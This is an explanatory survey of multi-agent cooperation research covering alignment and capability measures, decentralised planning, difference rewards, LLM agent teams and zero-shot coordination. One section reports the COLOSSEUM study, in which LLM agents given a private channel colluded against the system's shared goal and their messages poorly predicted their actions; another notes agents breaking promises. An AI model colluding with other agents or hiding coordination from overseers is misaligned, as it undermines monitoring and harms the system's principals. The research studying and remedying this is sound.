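Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's payoffs match its principal's. It equals 1 minus half the distance between the two sets of payoffs, after both are put on the common scale. Scores range from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. With the Euclidean norm, the second car and its passenger score 0.90, while the first car and its passenger score only 0.24. The first pair's score is low because the passenger most wants to be alone on the beachfront, an outcome the car ranks third.

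Individual capability is where an agent's payoff falls between the worst and the best it could get, given what the others do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first car is on the autobahn, the second can get between 2 and 3. If a faulty program drives the second car and chooses the autobahn nine times out of ten, it gets 2.9 on average and scores 0.9.

Collective alignment is the measure calculated above, and collective capability describes how far the agents overcome their differences. The worst equilibrium total is 6 and the best total is 8. For cars that make no mistakes, collective capability is the share of this gap that they are sure to close. Cars that always reach at least 7 score 0.5, and cars that toss a coin for the autobahn and obey the result score 1. The score doesn't depend on whether they use a contract, a social norm or some other means.

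### A bound on the principals' loss

The main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below its maximum. With L for this loss and n for the number of principals, it can be written as:

L ≤ (4K/n) × Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(E − F) + (1 − CC)(B − E)] + R

The first term accounts for misaligned agents. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of pair i, and Mᵢ is the size of that principal's payoffs, so disobedience counts for more when the principal's payoffs are larger. The constant K depends on the norm and is 1 for the Euclidean norm used here.

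The square brackets contain the agents' own average loss. B is their best possible average payoff, E is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and F is their worst average payoff with the mistakes they do make. E − F is the loss from individual mistakes. CC is collective capability, so (1 − CC)(B − E) is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.

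R depends on calibration, the relative weight each principal's payoff receives when the agents pursue their own total. For each principal and their agent, the calibration ratio is the size of the principal's payoffs divided by the size of the agent's. If all the ratios are equal, R can be set to zero. If they differ, agents may make trades that raise their own total but lower the principals' total.

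Suppose the passengers had the same payoffs as the cars, except that the first passenger's were ten times as large. Both cars would still be perfectly aligned, because the common scale removes differences in size, and either split would give the cars a total of 8. But the passengers' total would be 62 under one split and 26 under the other. Perfect alignment and capability therefore guarantee only a Pareto optimal outcome for the principals, not the highest total.

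The bound can be very loose. For the original passengers and two cars that make no mistakes but do not cooperate, the bound is about 4.3 per passenger. The actual loss is 2.5, and no choice of roads could make it more than 3.5. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying the sources of loss than for predicting its size.

Collective alignment affects the bound only through R, but it also limits what agents can achieve. If every car could have its favourite outcome at once, the total would be 12, but the highest total they can achieve is 8. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1.

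### Why obedience and agreement are not enough

Agents can serve their principals perfectly and still produce a terrible result. In the network game, each program does exactly what its user wants, and both users wait 3 milliseconds instead of 1. The loss would be much larger if each user waited 0.1 milliseconds when both installed the correct program and 3.9 when both installed the defective one, with the delays for different choices still at 0 and 4. Installing the defective program would still be better for each user whatever the other did, so both would wait 3.9 milliseconds. That is 3.8 milliseconds longer than if both had installed the correct program, or 95% of the range between the best and worst delays. With other delays, this share can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

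More similar goals do not necessarily lead to better outcomes. The travellers have a collective alignment of 0.92, because both prefer higher payments and they receive nearly the same amount in most outcomes. Yet they end up with 2 each when they could have had 100 each. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to prove that collective alignment can approach 1 while the loss approaches the whole possible range. Collective alignment averages over all outcomes, but an equilibrium can depend on small differences between neighbouring ones. In this game, a bonus of 2 leads the travellers to undercut each other until both claim 2.

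### Simulations

Sourbut and colleagues also tested how the four quantities affect principals' welfare in randomly generated games. They varied one quantity in steps from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, and at each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. For each game, they found the outcomes that agents with the specified capabilities could reach and averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes.

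The principals did better as each quantity rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Collective alignment capped welfare even when conditions were otherwise good. Further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes and different fixed values showed the same general pattern, but the bounds were looser in larger games and at lower fixed values.

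These results are evidence about the mathematics rather than about real agents. The researchers set the capabilities and selected the outcomes to match, so no program learned or negotiated anything. Random payoffs may also lack the structure of real conflicts such as the traveller's dilemma.

Applying the measures in practice would require estimating them from observations. In a separate test on 100 random games of each size, the researchers found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. A sample of outcomes with everyone's payoffs is enough to estimate alignment. To estimate capability, an observer must also know what the agents could have achieved but did not, and must see them act both alone and together.

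### Whether there is one collective goal

All these calculations use the sum of payoffs, or the average, as the collective goal. There are other standards. One is the product of the payoffs, which favours outcomes where nobody gets very little. Another is the lowest payoff, which takes account only of whoever is worst off. They rank the cars' outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Sum | Product | Lowest payoff |
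|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the autobahn | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| One on each road | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Both on the beachfront | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we judge these outcomes by the lowest payoff any car gets, self-interested cars already reach the best one. The price of anarchy is then 1, so a designer could not improve the result by this measure.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice should depend on which comparisons between people make sense. A sum requires a common unit, such as money, but a product doesn't, because multiplying one person's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, a product needs a reference point from which to count each person's gains, which is 0 in the table. If it were 2 instead, because each passenger could get that by staying at home, the product of the gains would be 1 with both cars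 on the autobahn and 0 with one on each road, reversing the table's ranking of these two outcomes.

The choice of welfare measure can change which policy looks best. In a small example with two travellers, Shilov and colleagues compared no toll with a toll of 4 on a congested road. The toll raised the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086 when welfare was the sum of the travellers' payoffs, lowered it from 1.134 to 1.057 when welfare was their product, and left it unchanged when welfare was the lowest payoff. They then simulated 14,178 trips on a simplified map of Zurich. Raising the toll within a certain range made traffic substantially more efficient as measured by the sum, but no toll they tried was better than none as measured by the lowest payoff.

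It may not be clear what "welfare" means for artificial agents. Sourbut and colleagues accept this and treat the agents' total welfare as a description of how the agents trade one agent's gains against another's. The exchange rate might come from the principals' instructions or from market prices, and it need not be fair.

Using any of these standards also requires deciding whose payoffs to include. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish research that helps an individual cooperate from research that takes the view of a planner for a whole population, and they warn that people can use skill at cooperation to exclude others. Trivedi and colleagues count the gains of the bidding agents and the auctioneer. They assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so the users' gain is always zero and the measure cannot show whether the market makes users better or worse off.

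In the two-car game, the people left out might be residents of the beachfront road. Suppose the noise and fumes from each passing car lower their utility by 3. The total then falls from 8 to 5 with one car on each road, but remains 6 with both cars on the autobahn. Splitting up is still best for the cars, but it is no longer best overall.

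## One designer: building agents to serve a common goal

When one designer builds every agent in a system and gives them all the same goal, the agents don't need to bargain. No agent gains by hiding its free hours or exaggerating its abilities, and they don't need an arbiter to enforce promises. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, compare this designer with a regulator who writes antitrust laws. The regulator has to work with people whose desires already exist, whereas the designer can choose the agents' entire "psychology". The designer therefore doesn't need auctions or other mechanisms that reward honesty.

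Some hard problems remain even when all the agents share a goal. An agent may see only part of what is going on. If it learns from results, it has to work out how much of a result it caused, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. When several joint plans are equally good, the agents have to settle on the same one.

Running everything from one central program would avoid all this, but it is often impractical. Wolpert and Tumer cite limited communication and computing power, and add that nobody may know what program the central computer should run. Their examples include groups of satellites, planetary rovers and the routing of network traffic.

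### The cost of partial information

Suppose the designer writes down in advance what each agent should do after anything it might observe, and the agents share one payoff and follow their instructions exactly. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues worked out how long it would take to find the best instructions.

A Markov decision process models decisions made step by step, where the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. In the decentralised version, each agent receives its own observation at every step and chooses its own action, while the next state and the payoff depend on everyone's actions. An earlier version of the paper, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, gives the example of two robots that push a box together. Sending messages takes time that the robots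 could spend pushing, so between messages each robot has to rely on its own sensors.

An agent's policy is a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have made. The number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Suppose two robots each have two possible actions and make one of two possible observations after each step. Over four steps, each robot can face 15 different histories, counting the empty one at the start, so it has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible policies. Together, the robots have about a billion possible pairs of policies, and adding a fifth step raises that to more than four billion billion.

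A problem with many options isn't necessarily hard, because a good algorithm may not need to try them all. If a single agent can see the whole state, the designer can work backwards from the last step, and the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A single agent with partial information is harder to plan for, but it can summarise its history as a probability for each possible state of the world and act on those probabilities. Two agents with different information cannot do this separately, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first has not seen, so the designer has to choose both policies together.

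Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could always guess correctly, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time. Unlike many hardness results, this one does not depend on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ. If another widely believed conjecture is true, the worst cases take more than exponential time, and *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that in practice they may take double exponential time.

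The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a square board can be filled with given types of tile, following rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the task, each agent sees a randomly chosen square and, without talking to the other, names a tile for it. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same square or if their tiles break the rules for neighbouring squares. Since each agent might see any square, they can be sure of never losing points only if they agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board. A board with sides of 2²⁰ squares takes only a short line to describe but has more than a trillion squares, so a small problem can require an enormous plan.

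The theorem concerns finding the best plan in the worst case, so a designer has several ways around it. Some problems have structure that makes them easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that if the agents do not affect each other's surroundings or observations and can together see the full state, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but probably much less so. Two rovers that explore opposite sides of a hill and add their finds to one score might fit these conditions.

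Communication also helps. If agents could share all their observations instantly and for free, each could follow the plan a central controller would make. But planning remains difficult when updates are regular but far apart. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method in which agents share information every K steps, and the number of states it must consider grows doubly exponentially with K. The designer can also accept a good plan instead of the best one. Methods that improve policies gradually may stop at one that no small change would improve, even if a very different policy would be better.

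### Team rewards and difference rewards

Instead of calculating agents' policies, designers often let the agents learn them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. The designer has to decide how to set each agent's reward.

The obvious choice is a team reward, which gives every agent the total for the whole system. This keeps the two cars in a split, but it becomes less useful as the number of agents grows. In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (1999), an earlier version of their work, Wolpert and Tumer explain that everyone else's actions swamp the effect of any one agent's, so the agent learns poorly, if at all.

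If there are 100 pairs of cars, each pair with its own autobahn and beachfront road, one car's choice changes the overall total by at most 8. When the other cars choose at random, the total from the other 99 pairs varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 33. So when a car correctly takes the beachfront, the total will often fall anyway because of other cars' choices on roads it never uses.

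Wolpert and Tumer's alternative, now usually called a difference reward, is the total minus what the total would have been without the agent. They called it "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

In the two-car game, if the first car were absent, the total would be 6 with the second car on the autobahn and 2 with it on the beachfront. The designer subtracts these amounts from the first car's team reward:

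| Second car | First car | First car's own payoff | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If the second car is on the autobahn, the first does better on the beachfront, where it earns 2 instead of 0. If the second is on the beachfront, the first does better on the autobahn, where it earns 6 instead of −2. The same is true for the second car, so the two splits are again equilibria. A car that joins the other on the autobahn earns 0 because the 3 it gains by driving there is cancelled by the 3 that the other car loses to congestion.

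Wolpert and Tumer judge rewards by two conditions. One is that the system is "factored", meaning that an agent can never raise its own reward by lowering the total while everyone else's choices stay fixed. A team reward meets this condition trivially. A difference reward meets it because the amount subtracted from the total does not depend on what the agent does, so the agent's reward changes by the same amount as the total. A car's own payoff does not meet it, because a car on the beachfront gains by joining the other on the autobahn even though the total falls.

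The other condition, "learnability", is that an agent can detect its own effect on its reward. Wolpert and Tumer measure this by comparing how much the reward changes when the agent acts differently with how much it changes when the others do. In the example with 100 pairs, the payoffs of the other 99 pairs are the same whether or not a given car is present, so they cancel out of its difference reward. Its partner is the only other car that affects that reward. With just one pair, there are no other pairs' payoffs to cancel, and the difference reward has no clear advantage. For example, if one car stays on the autobahn and the other switches from the autobahn to the beachfront, the team reward changes by 2 but the first car's difference reward changes by 6.

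In general, no reward can meet both conditions perfectly. A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on the agent's own action, but the right action often depends on what other agents do. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, the total is the product of two agents' numbers. Raising one number increases the total if the other is positive and decreases it if the other is negative, so no reward based on one number alone can be right in both cases.

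Neither reward determines which of the two cars should take the beachfront. If each car randomly takes the autobahn 80% of the time, neither can raise its average reward by changing how often it does so, under either the team reward or the difference reward. The average total is then only 6.4. A designer who knows which cars will meet can avoid this by assigning each car a road.

### An experiment with a crowded bar

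Wolpert and Tumer tested these rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Every week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night is worth the most when six agents come, and its value falls toward zero as the bar becomes more crowded. Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night, updates it after each visit and tends to choose nights with high estimates. The researchers deliberately used this very simple learning method for all the rewards and averaged the results over 50 runs.

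The agents eventually reached the highest total with either the team reward or the difference reward, but they took much longer with the team reward. When only one night counted toward the total, they took 1,250 weeks with the team reward, five times as long as with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. The difference reward also required less information, since an agent needed to know only how many others had come on its own night, while the team reward depended on attendance for the whole week.

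A third reward divided each night's value equally among the agents who came. It produced poor results that got worse as the agents learned, even though it seems fair and the agents' rewards add up to the total. When all nights count, an agent's share is largest on the least crowded night, which pushes the agents to spread out evenly. With 24 agents every night, the week is worth about 3.1, compared with a best possible total of about 13.2.

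The 13.2 comes from an odd arrangement in which six agents go to the bar on each of six nights and the other 132 all go on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. This is fine if the agents are parts of one machine, but if each agent served a different customer, the arrangement would serve 132 of those customers badly.

Difference rewards can fail if the designer misjudges whom an agent affects. In a further experiment, some agents were followers that always went to the bar on the night their leader chose. To calculate a leader's difference reward correctly, the designer must also remove its followers. Wolpert and Tumer started with random guesses about who influenced whom and chose payoffs that made wrong guesses as harmful as possible. The total was low and kept falling. After 500 weeks, they began revising the guesses by checking which agents tended to come on the same nights,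 and the system quickly reached the best result.

The approach also worked on a more practical problem, routing data through a simulated network. Routers that learned from approximate difference rewards delivered significantly more traffic than routers that always sent data by the shortest path. The shortest-path routers had perfect information about the network, but they ignored the congestion they caused for others.

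### Learners with some self-interest

If agents learn badly from a reward that depends on everyone, a little self-interest might help them. Radke, Larson and Brecht tested this in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) by giving each agent a weighted mixture of its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. They call the three weights, which add up to 1, the agent's "credo".

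Their main test was Cleanup, a game in which six agents, in three teams of two, share a river and an orchard. Picking an apple earns a reward of 1. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough, but cleaning it earns nothing directly. The researchers tried all 21 possible mixtures in steps of 20%, running each mixture eight times and giving every agent the same one.

Completely self-interested agents did worst, because too few of them cleaned the river. Agents with 20% self-interest and 80% interest in the whole population earned an average of 305.5 per episode, 33% more than the 230.3 earned by agents that cared only about the population's average. Agents with 20% self-interest and 80% interest in their team did almost as well, at 299.4. With 40% self-interest and 60% interest in the team, the average fell to 249.8.

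The difference came from how the agents divided the work. Under full common interest, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples. The cleaners received an equal share of every apple, so they had little incentive to try picking, and the group stayed stuck in this division. With 20% self-interest, two more agents learned to pick apples, and the two remaining cleaners could keep the river clean enough.

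Agents with a full common interest could have divided the work in the same way, and each would have received a higher reward, but they failed to learn to do so. The result is therefore not evidence that self-interest is a better goal. Radke and colleagues suspect that the cause was credit assignment, since each agent's effect on its reward becomes harder to detect as more agents share that reward. If so, self-interest helped by giving each agent a clearer signal, much as a difference reward does, but at the risk of encouraging agents to leave the cleaning to others.

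A second game fits this explanation. Radke and colleagues had 25 agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with random partners. An agent cooperates in this game by choosing the action "cooperate", so it has no roles to discover and much less to learn. Agents with fully common interests cooperated throughout, which gives the highest possible total, so adding self-interest could not improve the result.

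### Teams of language models

Designers usually give LLM agents a common goal by writing it into the agents' instructions. The agents don't need to learn from a reward during the task, but each still has access to only part of the work, and the others get information about that part only from its messages.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues measured when such teams are worth having. In their 2026 revision, they compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, task instructions and overall computing budget. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised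 team, the agents discussed the work as equals. A hybrid team combined a coordinator with discussion among the agents.

The results depended heavily on the task. For five of the six sets, the table gives the single agent's average score and the percentage by which the best and worst kinds of team scored above or below it.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
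| Web research | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repairs | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, independent teams gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. The average change across all the tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

The financial tasks suited teams because the agents could work on different parts at the same time. One could read the news, another search company filings and a third study a company's operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Crafting, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps that depend on each other. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory,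 which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

Kim and colleagues also used the logs to estimate how teams multiply errors. They calculated how much extra work coordination failures caused, counting a single agent as 1. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, whose coordinators could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, with an average success rate of 37.0% compared with 46.6%. The extra-work figure also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination. It is better evidence that unchecked mistakes waste effort than that they explain the differences in success.

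Checking also takes computation. Centralised teams used 285% more computation than a single agent, compared with 58% more for independent teams and 515% more for hybrid ones. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop being worthwhile once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models can solve more tasks alone, so by this rule teams should help with fewer tasks, though harder tasks may also become worth giving to a team.

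Kim and colleagues classified errors using a scheme that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories. Specification failures come from the way the designer set up the task or the agents' roles. Verification failures occur when nobody checks the result properly. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns between agents, which can happen even when the agents share a goal. For example, two agents working to finish the same report can ruin it because one misunderstands what the other has done.

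### Subgroups that depart from the common goal

Agents instructed to pursue the same goal may not all do so. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion, in which some agents work together at the expense of the system's intended goal. The researchers told LLM agents to maximise a joint score while scheduling meetings, assigning software tasks or arranging the transfer of hospital patients. They could calculate each agent's contribution to that score, so they could check what the agents did as well as what the agents wrote.

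In the main test, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting any improper use. With slightly more than half of the 19 models, the pair gained some advantage over the other agents, compared with runs in which all the agents shared one public channel. The effect on the joint score was small. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its own combined score, it gained an advantage with about four in five models, and the harm to the system as a whole was greater.

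The result without such instructions is weak evidence of a tendency to collude. The count includes every model with an advantage above zero, and chance alone would produce one for about half the models. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, so they may do better because they avoid duplicating each other's work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

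Messages alone were a poor guide to what agents would do. Some pairs gained an advantage although their conversations looked harmless. Others planned to collude but often did not carry out the plan. A designer who reads only the messages could therefore miss a real problem or raise a false alarm.

An agent's role also mattered. In the hospital task, groups told to pursue a different goal succeeded more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared resources. Groups made up only of department agents had fewer ways to influence the outcome.

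Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies for collusion, and both reduced it significantly. One monitored the private channel, and the other checked agents' claims against shared records instead of trusting their messages. A single designer can build in either remedy from the start, because no other company has to agree to open its agents' messages or records.

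## Several designers who want the same result

Suppose different companies build the two cars, and both companies want the highest total. Like the cars with two generous passengers, these cars may both give way and end up on the beachfront with a total of 0. Two self-interested cars would have reached 6. This is miscoordination, a bad joint result among agents whose goals do not conflict. The companies lack a convention, a shared rule for choosing between equally good outcomes.

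A single designer can pick almost any rule. Suppose one company programs its red cars so that the first to reach the junction takes the autobahn and the second takes the beachfront, while another company programs its blue cars to do the reverse. Two red cars always get a total of 8, and so do two blue cars. When a red car meets a blue one and the red car arrives first, both take the autobahn, for a total of 6. When the blue car arrives first, both take the beachfront and get nothing. If each car is equally likely to arrive first, the average total is 3, half of what selfish cars would get. Both rules are good, and the loss comes entirely from the companies choosing different ones.

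### Teamwork without preparation

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a group of strangers in a foreign park who run to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them share no language. Ad hoc teamwork is collaboration like this, between agents that have had no chance to coordinate beforehand. The two relief agencies' search robots face the same problem.

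Stone and colleagues propose comparing two agents as ad hoc teammates by taking a team that can do a task competently, removing one member at random and putting each candidate in its place in turn. The better candidate is the one whose teams score more in total over many tasks and teams. The test treats the teammates as fixed, because someone else programmed them and it may be too late to change them.

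A good teammate may have to make up for the others' weaknesses. In one example, two agents take turns pulling levers and add up their winnings. The first knows what all three levers pay on average. The second can reach only the two worse levers, knows nothing about them at the start and always pulls whichever has paid best so far. The first agent would earn most on its own turn by pulling the best lever, but the team may earn more if that agent sometimes pulls a worse one to show its partner what it pays.

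Zero-shot coordination is a related problem in which the agents have no time to learn about each other. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine carmakers whose vehicles meet in new traffic situations every day. The carmakers cannot agree in advance on what to do in each situation, so Hu and colleagues ask which training method the carmakers should agree on instead. Zero-shot coordination is easier than ad hoc teamwork in one respect, because each agent can assume that its partner was also built to work with strangers.

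### Private conventions

Designers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This tends to produce conventions that new partners do not share. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn something only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so two agents that trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do much better with the tenth lever, which both designers can single out because its payoff is different.

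Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method leads agents to this choice by training an agent with a copy of itself for which the equivalent levers have been shuffled. If the agent habitually pulls lever 3, its partner's "lever 3" is usually a different lever, so the habit earns little reward. Shuffling leaves the lever with the 0.9 reward in place, so both copies learn to choose it.

Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players build five coloured stacks in the right order, but see only each other's cards and rely on a limited supply of hints. Renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play shuffles them during training. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random starting point, and then paired them up.

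| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents played very well with their own partners but misread each other's hints. One hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard a card, while another took the same hint as a request to play a different card. Other-Play removed most of these misunderstandings and left the agents' scores with their own partners almost unchanged. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

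These results date from 2020, and Other-Play has limits that its inventors acknowledged. Someone has to tell the program which features of the game are interchangeable. The method also doesn't remove all private conventions. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is just as arbitrary but still works however the colours are shuffled.

The designers still have to agree on a learning algorithm. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that earlier work assumes this agreement, though it doesn't assume shared labels for actions and observations. A company that uses Other-Play gains little if its partner uses ordinary self-play, because its agent would pull the 0.9 lever while the partner's agent pulled one of the other nine.

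People who can't talk to each other usually coordinate by relying on labels. Two friends who lose each other in New York will each think of a famous place to meet, though thousands of street corners would do equally well. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such choices focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term, and explains that they depend on shared cues beyond the payoffs. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, so they might find focal points more easily than agents trained only on the card game Hanabi.

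### Language models from different developers

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that leading LLM agents at first failed to coordinate even in very simple games. The agents reasoned poorly about what their partners would do and made little use of meaningful labels.

Agents that can talk can also agree on a convention as they go. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each agent received a map with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but the researchers didn't tell them how to describe squares or moves. A pair scored 1 if it reached the goal, and less the farther away it finished.

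The researchers tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, and paired selected models from different developers. The table lists scores for everyday models from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

| Speaks first | With Grok 3 Mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
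| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The pairs of models from different developers averaged 0.74 and the pairs of copies averaged 0.67, which suggests that separate design was not the main obstacle. Some weaker models did do better with their own copies. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 with its copy and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with its own, but together they scored 0.28 or 0.32, depending on which spoke first.

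Most of the loss already appeared when a model worked with a copy of itself. Nearly every model did worse with a copy than it did alone with both half-maps. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. They did not notice the mix-up at once because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. Two agents with the same designer and the same goal can therefore still lack a shared convention.

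The opening message often determined whether they found one. OpenAI's o3 usually began by laying out its map and explaining its coordinates. When it worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. The score was lower partly because o3 imitated its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the first message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took over. This substantially improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have given away the route.

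Other tests also suggest that an agent's general skill at teamwork matters more than who built its partner. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) teamed xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini to play Hanabi. In teams of its own copies, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw in self-play agents. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming jobs to share and found that they completed 3 in 10, while pairs of human programmers completed 9 in 10 under the same constraints. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, and even when they communicated well, they broke promises.

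The strongest results so far come from agents that write a program to play for them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would play well with players built by strangers. The models could test a program only by having it play with itself, and the finished program ran without further help from the model.

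One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks work in the same kitchen but don't have all the same information about which dish to make. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some kitchens, the cooks must work out what each other's signals mean during the game. The table gives average scores for one such kitchen. "Strangers" are players from separate runs of the same method.

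| Method | Score with itself | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Players run by different models also worked well together. In every version of Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai that Chirra and colleagues tested, they scored higher than earlier methods had, even when each earlier method was paired with another run of itself. The best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, which come from rival companies.

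Testing a method only against itself can be misleading, as results in Hanabi show. Agents from one recent training method scored 24.4 with each other, even when they had trained separately, but only 4.4 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.5 with each other and 14.9 with the bot. When the researchers gave the model a written description of the conventions, its programs scored 20.3 with the bot, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. A capable model can apparently adopt a written convention without joint training.

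It is less clear how separate these designers were. The models learned from similar text and may have picked up the same habits, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge. Memorizing the games probably doesn't explain all of the results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. The instructions also mattered. They told each model to avoid private conventions. When the researchers asked only for the highest score with a copy, the more capable models wrote players whose scores fell more when paired with strangers. Two companies that want the same result therefore also have to want their agents to be compatible and ask the models for that.

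### Bots on Wikipedia

For over two decades, volunteers have written bots that fix links, check spelling and remove vandalism on Wikipedia. The bots have many different designers, who all want to improve the encyclopedia. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied how often these bots undid each other's work. They collected every edit to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article.

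On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Bots were also more likely than humans to revert each other back and forth, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meant bots could have long, pointless fights, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

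The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, as the researchers noted, because bots make far more edits than people. Reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Most reverts between bots came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers suggested that small differences in the editions' naming rules may have caused these reverts.

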